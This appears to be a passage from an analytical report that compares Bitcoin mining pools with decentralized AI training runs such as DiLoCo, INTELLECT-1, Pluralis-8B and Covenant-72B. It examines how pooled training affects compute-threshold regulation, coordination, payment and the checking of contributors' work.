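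Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, closed its pool on 10 November. In the preceding week the pool had found one of about 925 blocks, CFi.CN reported in *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026). Its hash rate had fallen from about 26 quintillion guesses a second in December 2025 to 9.2 quintillion in October. Even if every remaining member had moved to Foundry, Foundry's share would have risen by about one percentage point. Binance's pool is also on mainnet.observer's list of pools that relay AntPool's jobs, so its closure probably didn't remove an independent source of blocks, though it did remove a company that admitted and paid miners.

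### Why the largest pool does not absorb the rest

Cong and colleagues argue that concentration among pools tends to limit itself. They compared pools' fees and growth each month with their size the month before, and found that larger pools charged more and grew more slowly in each of three periods, 2012–2014, 2015–2016 and 2017–2018.

Their explanation is that the total reward is fixed, so when a pool attracts machines new to the network, some of the newcomers' income comes at the expense of the pool's existing members. If the new machines equal 1% of the network, a pool that starts with 1% of the network gains about 0.99% of the total reward, while one that starts with 30% gains only about 0.7%. The operator of the large pool therefore has less reason to cut its fee to attract new machines, and can earn more by charging its loyal existing members. This restraint on fee cuts does not apply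 when machines move from a rival pool, because the total hash rate then stays the same.

This theory is consistent with a market in which three operators hold two-thirds of the hash rate and none can take over the others. Bitcoin's history since 2018 looks roughly like this. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020, reached 30% of the hash rate in January 2023 and then mostly stopped growing. But the combined share of the two largest pools rose from less than 30% in May 2017 to more than 55% in December 2023, by b10c's count.

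The finding on fees may also be out of date. Foundry now lists a fee of 0%, according to a guide from the equipment seller Million Miner, though a listed fee is not the whole price, since pools can also differ in how they credit transaction fees. A comparison based on pools' names also can't detect when several pools work from one operator's templates. The study gives good reason to doubt that one pool will take over Bitcoin, but much less reason to expect that power over blocks will be widely spread.

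### Pools without a controlling operator

Miners can share rewards without an operator, as they have in P2Pool since 2011. Each member runs a full copy of Bitcoin's software and assembles blocks independently. Members record their shares on a second, smaller chain that they maintain together, adding a new share about every 30 seconds. Every candidate block contains a list of payments to the miners of recent shares. If a member finds a valid Bitcoin block, the block pays those miners directly, as Romiti and colleagues note, so no operator holds the money. If a member alters the list, the others reject the share.

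P2Pool's weakness is its 30-second interval, which limits the whole pool to 2,880 shares a day, however many people join. If P2Pool had 1% of Bitcoin's current hash rate, the home machine from the previous section would find a share about once every 18 days. At 10%, the wait would be about six months. A conventional operator avoids this by giving small machines an easier target. As P2Pool grows, it therefore becomes less useful to small miners, the people a pool is meant to help. Members also have to maintain a full node, and those with slow connections lose shares. P2Pool never attracted more than a small percentage of the network, and it is not among the 20 largest pools in D-Central's table for June 2026, the last of which had found three blocks in a month.

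Newer protocols keep the operator but let miners choose which transactions go in a block. Under Stratum V2, a miner can run a Bitcoin node, build a block template and declare it to the pool. The operator checks that the block would pay the pool correctly, then credits the miner's shares as usual. This feature is called job declaration, and a pool can adopt the rest of Stratum V2 without it. OCEAN, a smaller pool, offers something similar through its own protocol, DATUM.

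*PPLNS with job declaration* (2024), by a contributor to Stratum V2, notes that the protocol lets each pool decide how to count shares and divide rewards. *SV2 Extensions for Payout Verification and Job Size at Scale* (NexusPool by SH, 2026) adds that members cannot check, before the pool finds a block, how the reward will be split, and proposes an extension to fix this. Even a miner who chooses every transaction currently needs the operator to accept the work and pay for it.

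Few miners have taken up even this limited independence. In early 2026, OCEAN and DEMAND (a pool built around job declaration) together had less than 5% of the hash rate, according to Bitcoin Index's *Stratum V2 in 2026*. OCEAN's share in October was 2.9%, and some of that may have come from members who used ready-made templates. More miners may follow, since Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool, MARA and SpiderPool joined the protocol's working group in May, according to D-Central's *Stratum V1 vs V2 Support Matrix*. But joining does not commit these pools to offering job declaration, or their members to using it.

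Miners leave block building to pool operators mostly for practical reasons. Miners who want to build blocks have to run and update a node, and they may also need translation software, since most mining firmware supports only Stratum V1. They usually earn nothing extra for this work, and the benefit, a Bitcoin network that is harder to censor, goes to everyone who uses it. An operator can also offer steady pay out of its own reserves, which a pool without an operator cannot easily match.

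### When the law reaches a pool

American financial rules already distinguish pool operators from their members. May 2019 guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network classifies an operator who only passes on members' earnings as not a money transmitter. An operator who also hosts wallets for members is one, and must register, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. The duty depends on what the operator does for its members, so the agency can apply it without finding each machine. Regulators can also decide that a pool creates no such duty. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in March 2025 that joining a mining pool does not in itself involve buying a security, partly because they considered the operator's role mainly administrative.

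Sanctions have influenced which transactions operators accept. In May 2021 the American mining company Marathon, now MARA, began producing blocks that excluded transactions involving addresses on the Treasury's sanctions list. It stopped within a month, after heavy criticism from other Bitcoin users. In November 2023 b10c noticed that several transactions from sanctioned addresses were missing from F2Pool's blocks even though they offered adequate fees. One of the pool's founders acknowledged the filter and said he would turn it off. No regulator had publicly ordered the filtering in either case. Both companies changed the contents of their blocks without any action from the people whose machines did the hashing, and both could reverse the change the same way.

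Neither filter stopped the transactions, because other pools still accepted them. If Foundry alone refused a transaction today, its expected wait would rise from 10 minutes to about 14. If AntPool and F2Pool also refused it, the wait would rise to about 28 minutes, given their October shares. The three operators could exclude the transaction almost completely only if they also refused to build on any block containing it, which they could do with their combined 64% of the hash rate. This concentration, which alarms Bitcoin's developers, would make such a rule much easier to enforce.

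China went further and drove operators out. After it tightened its ban on cryptocurrency business in September 2021, SparkPool, then the second-largest Ethereum mining pool, stopped accepting new users in mainland China and closed within a week. Miners abroad also lost the service, but they kept their machines and could connect them to another pool.

### What mining predicts for pooled compute

Almost all Bitcoin miners came to rely on a few companies to run their pools, even though mining needs almost no coordination, anyone can check the work, and the protocol pays the reward automatically. Someone had to keep the accounts, maintain the servers and absorb the risk, and most miners preferred to leave that to a specialist. A pooled training run would need someone to do similar jobs, and also to choose a model and data. It will therefore probably have a coordinator, and the law can impose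 duties on that coordinator without first identifying every contributor.

Mining pools are weaker evidence on whether that coordinator would be easy to find. Mining is legal in most countries, and pool operators advertise because they want customers. Someone starting a training run to escape a threshold would have reason to stay anonymous, or to work from a country that has no threshold. Bitcoin's largest pool operators are spread across jurisdictions. Foundry is in New York, and AntPool belongs to a Chinese manufacturer.

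Shutting down an operator also leaves the members' hardware intact. When SparkPool and Binance's pool closed, their members could resume work elsewhere within minutes, because hashing is the same work in any pool. Contributors to a training run could switch as easily only if another run were open to them. To continue the original run, they would need a saved copy of the partly trained model and someone willing to take over as operator.

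## Whether a training run can be split as hashing can

Mining is easy to split because no guess depends on any other, whereas training consists of many small corrections, each of which starts from the result of the last. At every step, the software measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each parameter. It then makes the adjustment, so the next batch is processed by a slightly different model.

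The usual way to split training is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The machines average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. A gradient contains one number per parameter, so at every step each machine must send and receive as many numbers as the model has parameters. By contrast, a miner who finds a share sends the pool only a short message.

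A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows what this would mean over home connections. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits, and each machine has to move the gradient twice, once to combine it with the others and once to share the result. One step therefore needs

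2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. For 235,000 steps that comes to more than 5,000 years, not counting any time spent on computing. Extra contributors would not shorten the wait, because each of them would have to exchange the whole gradient too. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that a home connection could synchronise in ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

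### Synchronising less often

The main remedy is to let each node take many steps alone before it exchanges anything. This idea, known as local SGD (for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure described above), is older than large language models. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adapted it to these models. One round of DiLoCo goes as follows.

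1. All k nodes start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Node i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each node calculates how far its copy has moved, θ − θᵢ, and the nodes average these differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every node receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

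The outer optimiser uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Simply averaging the copies worked much less well. The copies drift apart during a round because each trains on different data, and the method depends on the nodes averaging them before they drift too far.

Nodes now communicate once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters with H set to 500. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing and data. Raising H from 50 to 1,000, which made the nodes work alone for longer, increased perplexity by only 2.9%. With H at 500, Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years of communication would fall to about 11 years.

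### Sending less each time

Nodes can also shrink what they send. Quantisation rounds each number to fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, such as the largest. Software often stores whatever these methods leave out and adds it to a later message, so that small but persistent corrections are eventually sent.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) combined 4-bit numbers with two changes to when nodes communicate. Nodes synchronise one fragment of the model at a time, and they continue training while a fragment is in transit. The table lists the savings separately because only some of these methods reduce the total amount of data sent.

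| Method | Effect on communication |
|---|---|
| DiLoCo, synchronising every H steps | total traffic falls H-fold, for example 100- or 500-fold |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | total traffic falls fourfold |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | total traffic falls eightfold |
| Sending a quarter of the numbers | total traffic falls up to fourfold |
| Synchronising in fragments | same total traffic, but a much lower peak |
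| Training during synchronisation | same total traffic, but less waiting |

In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept the processors busy 95% of the time on connections of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second to do the same. The bandwidth needed hardly grew with the size of the model, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending data. The actual training runs used two copies of each model, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

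A gigabit a second is also about 17 times the upload speed of a typical home. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size trained with ordinary DiLoCo. Each site needed 1.7 gigabits a second, even with 300 steps between synchronisations and processors idle half the time.

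The techniques also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested Streaming DiLoCo's overlap without its fragments or its 4-bit numbers. At low bandwidth, this saved almost no time over ordinary DiLoCo. Two attempts to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way failed when the model's errors grew out of control, one after about 500 steps and the other after about 900. The paper concludes that synchronising in fragments probably keeps the full method stable. Multiplying the savings in the table therefore gives only an upper limit on the combined saving. For the DeepSeek-sized model, 500-step rounds and 4-bit numbers would in theory cut communication time to about 16 months.

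### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect used the basic method over real connections in late 2024, training the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens in 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says that 30 contributors supplied machines on three continents, with at most 14 nodes active at once. Each node was a server with eight H100 processors, and the links between nodes carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits a second.

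The nodes worked alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged their differences as 8-bit numbers. Together, these measures cut the traffic 400-fold. How long the exchange took depended on how far apart the nodes were.

| Location of nodes | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
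| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

On a 60-megabit home connection the same exchange would have taken about 44 minutes, longer than the work it followed.

INTELLECT-1 was respectable for a model of its size and date. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's LaMA models, also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 did worse than both. These comparisons can't show how much scattering the machines hurt performance, because the models were also trained on different data, and Prime Intellect did not train the same model in a single data centre.

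The run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute. That is three-fifths of the figure at which the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose, and less than a hundredth of the EU's limit for systemic risk. Epoch AI estimated that the same connections could support a model eight times larger if the run used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of them. Since larger models also need more text, training this one would take about 64 times the compute. Covenant AI was using a similar strategy for a model of 72 billion parameters. Streaming could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just past the EU's limit but well short of California's. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not yet tested many of these methods at scale or in combination.

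### Nodes that drop out or fall behind

In ordinary DiLoCo, every node has to finish its steps before any can go on. INTELLECT-1's software could drop a node that stopped responding, but when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The team also chose to pause the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes each new node took to download the model.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a method that largely removes this waiting. Groups of machines train at their own speeds, and a central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever groups are ready. The synchroniser gives more weight to groups that have processed more text and none to absent groups. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed as well as models trained by data parallelism.

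The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The decoupled system still spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could shrink after failures and grow again. Another experiment added spare machines for part of the run, up to three times the regular number. The decoupled run finished in 62% of its normal time, while data parallelism needed 80%.

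A pool of volunteers would also have to cope with uneven speeds, sudden departures and machines that are free only at night. But Google tested its solution on its own hardware, under one scheduling system. Each group was a cluster large enough to hold the whole model, and everything passed through the central synchroniser. This is distributed training in the sense Kryś and colleagues proposed. Google's method makes it more practical for one company to spread a run across several data centres, but doesn't by itself let home computers join the pool.

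### The memory limit

DiLoCo and its successors require every node to hold a full copy of the model, and compressing the traffic between nodes does not reduce the memory this takes. Training stores at least three numbers for each parameter: its value and two running averages kept by the optimiser. At four bytes per number, INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters take 120 gigabytes, and a model with 100 billion takes 1,200. "Streaming DiLoCo" gives the latter figure as 1,117 because it counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, while the eight H100s in one of INTELLECT-1's nodes had 640 in total.

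A run large enough to pass a threshold would normally train a much larger model. Charles and colleagues assume that the best use of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the rule of thumb, training compute is then 120 times the square of the number of parameters, if the model uses all of them on every token. A run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion parameters. Each copy would need about 3,500 gigabytes, or six servers like INTELLECT-1's. At 10^26 FLOP, the model would have about 900 billion parameters and need 11,000 gigabytes. The run that Epoch AI imagined on INTELLECT-1's connections would train a model with 160 billion parameters, three times as many as each of INTELLECT-1's nodes could hold in this form.

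Developers can ease the limit by storing numbers less precisely or moving some of them to a server's ordinary memory, which is larger and slower. They could also train a smaller model on more text, but a model with 10 billion parameters would need 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and would gain less and less from each additional trillion.

A machine must be able to hold the whole model to join a DiLoCo run, while mining has no such minimum size. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that methods requiring a full copy of the model on every node are infeasible for individuals, and that a pool of individuals would have to split the model across their machines.

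### Splitting the model itself

A language model is a stack of layers, and text passes through them in order. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to a machine holding the next stage. After the last stage, corrections travel back through the stages in reverse order. A home computer can take part if one stage fits in its memory, but the machines have to exchange data constantly as text moves through the stack.

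*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can be trained in stages on unreliable machines. Several machines hold each stage, and the software assembles temporary pipelines from them at random and rebalances the stages when a machine fails. The team used small, interruptible cloud processors with connections below 200 megabits a second to train a model with a billion parameters, which would have had about 13 billion if it had not reused its layers. Splitting becomes easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, so each machine has more time to send its results.

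Pluralis Research, a company that builds such systems, found a way to compress the results sent between stages, cutting traffic by up to 99% (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, *Subspace Networks*, 2025). Billion-parameter models trained this way over 80-megabit connections learned as well as models trained in a data centre with 100-gigabit links.

The largest test came in 2026, when Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in a run called Pluralis-8B. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pluralis compressed the data sent between stages. A stage would normally send 5,120 numbers for each token, or 671 megabits for a passage of 4,096 tokens, which takes over three seconds at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed the layers so that everything they add lies within a fixed space of about 51 dimensions. A stage then sends only about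 51 numbers per token, and the next stage can reconstruct the rest exactly. The restriction limits what each layer can do, but it did not slow learning in Pluralis's smaller experiments.

Machines holding the same stage also have to keep their parameters in sync. Every 20 steps, Agora averages 5% of them in the background, choosing a different 5% each time. For one layer, this means sending about half a gigabit instead of ten.

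Over 40 days, 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, contributed to training Pluralis-8B. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre, and the pool processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as H100s in one place. The model was split into seven stages, so each machine held about 1.2 billion parameters on average, or roughly 15 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter.

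This is the best evidence so far that owners of ordinary graphics cards can train a sizeable language model together. But the run was far less open than a mining pool, which any machine can join. Contributors needed a 200-megabit connection, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for typical home uploads. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, kept four of its machines in each stage in between, and calculated the averages only on its own machines. The company's machines together therefore held the whole model, although no single contributor did. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and describe a protocol without central orchestration as a goal.

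Joining took about seven hours at the run's usual speed, whereas a miner can change pools in minutes. A new contributor usually began with outdated parameters, so Agora made the contributor's node follow the run for 400 steps and then process text for another 100 before it could influence the averages.

Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and less than a three-hundredth of the EU's limit. Avraham and colleagues calculate that bandwidth would become less of a problem in larger models, for the same reason as in SWARM, but other difficulties would grow. At Pluralis-8B's average stage size, a model with 290 billion parameters would need about 240 stages instead of seven. In Agora, each piece of text returns to a coordinating program after every stage, so the text would make hundreds of trips across the internet before the model could learn from it. Larger stages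 would mean fewer trips, but would require more memory and take longer for new contributors to download.

### Generating answers

Reinforcement learning, one part of modern training, comes much closer to mining. The model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and training then adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. A machine writing one answer needs nothing from the machines writing the others, and it can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), writing answers on the scattered machines took four times as much compute as the training itself, according to Epoch AI.

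Some machines still have to perform the updates, and in that run a separate set of training nodes did so. A machine that writes answers also has to hold the whole model, though not the optimiser's additional numbers. Computing power used for reinforcement learning also counts towards California's and New York's thresholds.

### What many copies cost

Averaging copies of a model that were trained separately works slightly less well than training one model with all the machines in step (data parallelism), and the penalty grows with the number of copies. Charles and colleagues measured this penalty by training models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, tuning the settings for each. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies gave a loss (average prediction error) 1.1% higher than data parallelism did.

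That small difference matters because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the same experiments, doubling the compute reduced loss by only about 3%. Epoch AI concluded from these results that going from one copy to eight raises loss about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

It then extended the pattern to 10,000 nodes. If every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the operations needed to produce an equally good model by 1.5, then 10,000 copies, which is about 4.4 eightfold increases, multiply them by 1.5^4.4, or roughly six. A pool of that size would therefore need about six times as many operations as a data centre.

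The starting figure of 1.5 is uncertain, and over so long an extrapolation, small changes to it greatly change the result. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their runs, in which loss is proportional to N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116 for a model with N parameters and M copies. Since compute grows with the square of N, using M copies multiplies the compute needed to reach the same loss by M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.24. This is a larger increase than Epoch AI's estimate, while the result for the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone gives a smaller one.

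| Basis for the estimate | Cost of 8 copies | Cost of 10,000 copies | Data-centre run as good as a pooled run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fully tuned model only | 1.25 times | 2.7 times | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5 times | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Formula fitted to all models | 1.6 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Even this range assumes that the same pattern holds up to 1,250 times the largest number of copies tuned in the study. The results could be better or worse. With eight copies, the penalty shrank steadily as models grew, from a factor of 1.9 at 90 million parameters to 1.25 at 2.4 billion. But it may not continue to shrink. With four copies, the loss was 0.18% above data parallelism at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% above it at 10 billion, although Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for these two models instead of tuning them.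 In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues went from eight copies to 64, each doing as much work as before. This eightfold increase in compute improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small and had probably already learned most of what it could, so a larger one might have gained more.

Training efficiency also depends on the number of model copies, which can be smaller than the number of contributors. If seven machines share each copy, as in a seven-stage pipeline, 10,000 machines hold about 1,400 copies. But Agora's averaging method differs from DiLoCo's, and nobody has measured its efficiency with close to that many copies.

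### Operations and quality

A training-compute threshold counts operations, regardless of how much the model learns from them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a pool of 10,000 nodes needs about six times as many operations as a data centre to train an equally good model. The pool would reach California's limit of 10^26 operations with a model that a data centre could train with about 1.7 × 10^25, and the EU's limit of 10^25 with one that a data centre could train with about 1.7 × 10^24. For a model of given quality, a threshold is therefore stricter on a large pool than on a data centre.

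Time spent waiting for the network, by contrast, adds nothing to a run's total operations, because an idle processor performs none. INTELLECT-1's pauses and most of Pluralis-8B's slowdown therefore lengthened those runs without bringing them closer to any compute limit. A regulator who estimates a run's total from chip-hours will overestimate it unless they allow for this idle time.

Training many copies of a model at once reduces quality for a crowd of contributors, but hardly at all for a developer with a few large sites. In Charles and colleagues' tests at 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than data parallelism and four did only slightly worse. A company that split a run between two or three data centres to stay below a hardware threshold would therefore lose almost nothing in quality.

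## Recruiting, paying and checking strangers

Unlike a company that splits a run between its own data centres, the organiser of a pooled run has to persuade many owners to lend their machines, replace those who leave and filter out false work. The largest attempt so far produced Covenant-72B, a language model that the company Covenant AI trained on outside contributors' machines.

### The Covenant-72B run

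*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion parameters that was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is nearly five times the threshold at which the European Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose, but only a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

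Each contributor, or peer, used a variant of DiLoCo to train a full copy of the model alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. The peer then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits for its position. This made the message 146 times smaller than the full set of changes, and the exchange took 70 seconds on average.

The paper gives connection speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds. Each peer had to download a message of about 2 gigabytes from every other peer. With 20 peers, that would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits a second, so the real connections were probably several times faster.

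Anyone could register, whereas INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors. At least 70 peers contributed at some point, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round. Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain accounts, and they call 70 a minimum because accounts can change owners. But one owner could have run several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 owners.

These contributors were small only compared with a leading AI company. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. At 12 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes about 870 gigabytes of memory, enough to fill 27 of the largest gaming cards. Such a machine rents for about $50 an hour, according to *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, published by the Bittensor community site TAO Daily. The home Bitcoin miner in the earlier examples earns about $5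 a day.

The resulting model was competent by the standards of a few years earlier. The table compares it with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, and with Consilience, a pooled run by Nous Research that admitted only approved contributors. Scores are percentages, and the compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
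|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (pooled) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2, 65B (data centre) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (data centre) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| Consilience, 40B (pooled, unfinished) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |

Covenant-72B trailed both K2 and LLaMA-2 on MMLU until roughly the last 1% of its training, when Covenant AI switched to a selected mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other text. Its score then rose from 62.5 to 67.1, which gave it the lead. The comparison therefore supports rough parity with data-centre models, but it can't isolate the effect of pooling. A large pooled run doesn't guarantee such parity, since Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but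 was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

### Scale instead of steady income

A Bitcoin miner earns the same on average alone as in a pool, and joins one for steadier income. But an owner who trains a model alone gets a different and worse model. Covenant-72B took 6,190 rounds to train, or about three months without interruptions. One of its peers working alone for that long could have performed about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 16 billion parameters, while the pool's total is enough for one with about 63 billion. The peer would have needed three and a half years to match that total.

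The gap is wider for owners of consumer graphics cards. The 330 nodes in Pluralis-8B supplied less than 10^20 FLOP each on average, enough to train a model with under a billion parameters. Training pools therefore exist to reach a scale that members cannot reach alone, so a machine is worth more inside the pool than outside it, whereas mining assumes the two values are equal.

Cong and colleagues found that the size of a mining pool need not matter to miners, who can get equally steady pay from several small pools. This probably doesn't hold for training pools, although nobody has tested the inference on a real market. Ten small training pools would produce ten small models, each about a third the size of the one they could have trained together. Most users want the best model they can get, so an hour of training is worth more in the largest pool.

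The same authors found that large mining pools have little reason to cut fees to attract new machines, because the total reward is fixed. In training, new contributors can make the model more valuable, so existing members may gain from their arrival even after sharing the proceeds. This favours fewer, larger pools in training than in mining, and hence fewer coordinators for a regulator to find.

However, some factors discourage pools from growing or merging. Extra copies of a model make training less efficient, and doubling the compute lowers prediction error by only about 3%. Covenant AI capped each round at 20 contributors, although more were usually available. Pools may also specialise in different kinds of model or distrust one another. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Nous Research have all run separate projects instead of combining their contributors' machines.

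### Volunteers and free riders

Training a model doesn't automatically generate a payment, as mining a Bitcoin block does, so contributors go unpaid unless someone sells access to the model, issues tokens or donates money.

Volunteers have trained small models. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, by Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, cites a community that trained a language model with 72.5 million parameters on consumer hardware. Training took 22 days, compared with more than three months for a server with eight V100 processors. The organisers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed they all computed honestly. Pluralis later trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters through a volunteer network, according to Epoch AI. But Long argues that volunteers alone will never match the computing power of the largest companies.

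Volunteers have less reason to contribute if the finished model will be free for everyone. Covenant AI published its model under a licence that lets anyone use it. A contributor who rented a machine for three months at $50 an hour would have spent about $110,000 and received the same model as someone who had contributed nothing. This free-rider problem matters least to owners of idle gaming cards, who pay for little more than electricity, but they are also the people who can contribute the least computing power.

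### Paying in tokens

Covenant AI's contributors earned tokens. The run took place on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and rules for rewarding participants. Its founding document describes it as "run by miners, like Bitcoin, who can exist globally and anonymously" (quoted in *Bittensor Protocol*, 2025).

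At a rental price of $50 an hour, the computing for Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.6 million. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $340 million. All of Bittensor's tokens had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, so a run that size would be a serious expense even for the largest network of this kind.

Miners on both networks depend on the price of a token. But while Bitcoin's software automatically determines which block earns the reward, someone has to write rules for which AI work deserves payment, and bad rules can encourage the wrong behaviour. In an August 2024 contest on another Bittensor subnet, participants each trained a complete model of up to 14 billion parameters. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest's winner-takes-all rewards encouraged participants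 to hoard their models. Such contests also recreate the all-or-nothing income that drives Bitcoin miners into pools.

### Paying in ownership

Long proposed a third form of payment, in which contributors own part of the model. Contributors would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they had done. Using the model would require these credentials, which contributors could sell or lend to users, much as companies now sell access to their models. The model would stay spread over the contributors' machines, which would run it together to answer users' questions.

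The scheme works only if nobody can copy the model out of the network. Anyone with a copy could run it more cheaply in a single data centre, and the credentials would lose their value. Long therefore requires that no group of participants can extract a usable copy for less than it would cost to train the model from scratch. A run like Covenant-72B can't meet this requirement, because every peer holds the whole model.

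Extracting a model is at least harder if each machine holds only a few of its layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops a method for training and running models split this way without ever assembling the complete parameters. Avraham and colleagues present their system as one in which no single party has the whole model. But Pluralis's own machines held every layer of Pluralis-8B, so contributors would have had to trust the company not to keep a copy.

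Even a perfectly protected model has to earn money. Long accepts that a data centre could serve the same model at lower cost than a scattered network. A company with a comparable model of its own would have the same cost advantage without extracting the network's model. Ownership would therefore attract contributors only if they expected their model to be better than the cheaper alternatives, or to offer something the alternatives lacked.

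### Checking an update

Long found no proof of training work for large models that can be checked with nearly as little computation as a mining share. Even repeating the work isn't a conclusive check, because computers round numbers and add them in different orders, so two machines that both do the work correctly can get slightly different results from the same data.

He suggests making cheating unprofitable with deposits and random checks. Suppose an update costs c to compute and earns r, and the coordinator recomputes a fraction p of all updates. It catches every false update it checks, and then keeps the cheat's deposit S. An honest contributor gains r − c per update, and one who sends made-up numbers gains (1 − p)r − pS on average. Honesty pays better if

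S > c/p − r

If the coordinator checks one update in a hundred and pays roughly what an update costs, the deposit has to exceed the cost of 99 updates. For a peer in Covenant-72B, that would be about $1,750, which is small compared with the price of the hardware. But the deposit deters only people who cheat for money. Someone who wants to damage the model may accept losing the deposit.

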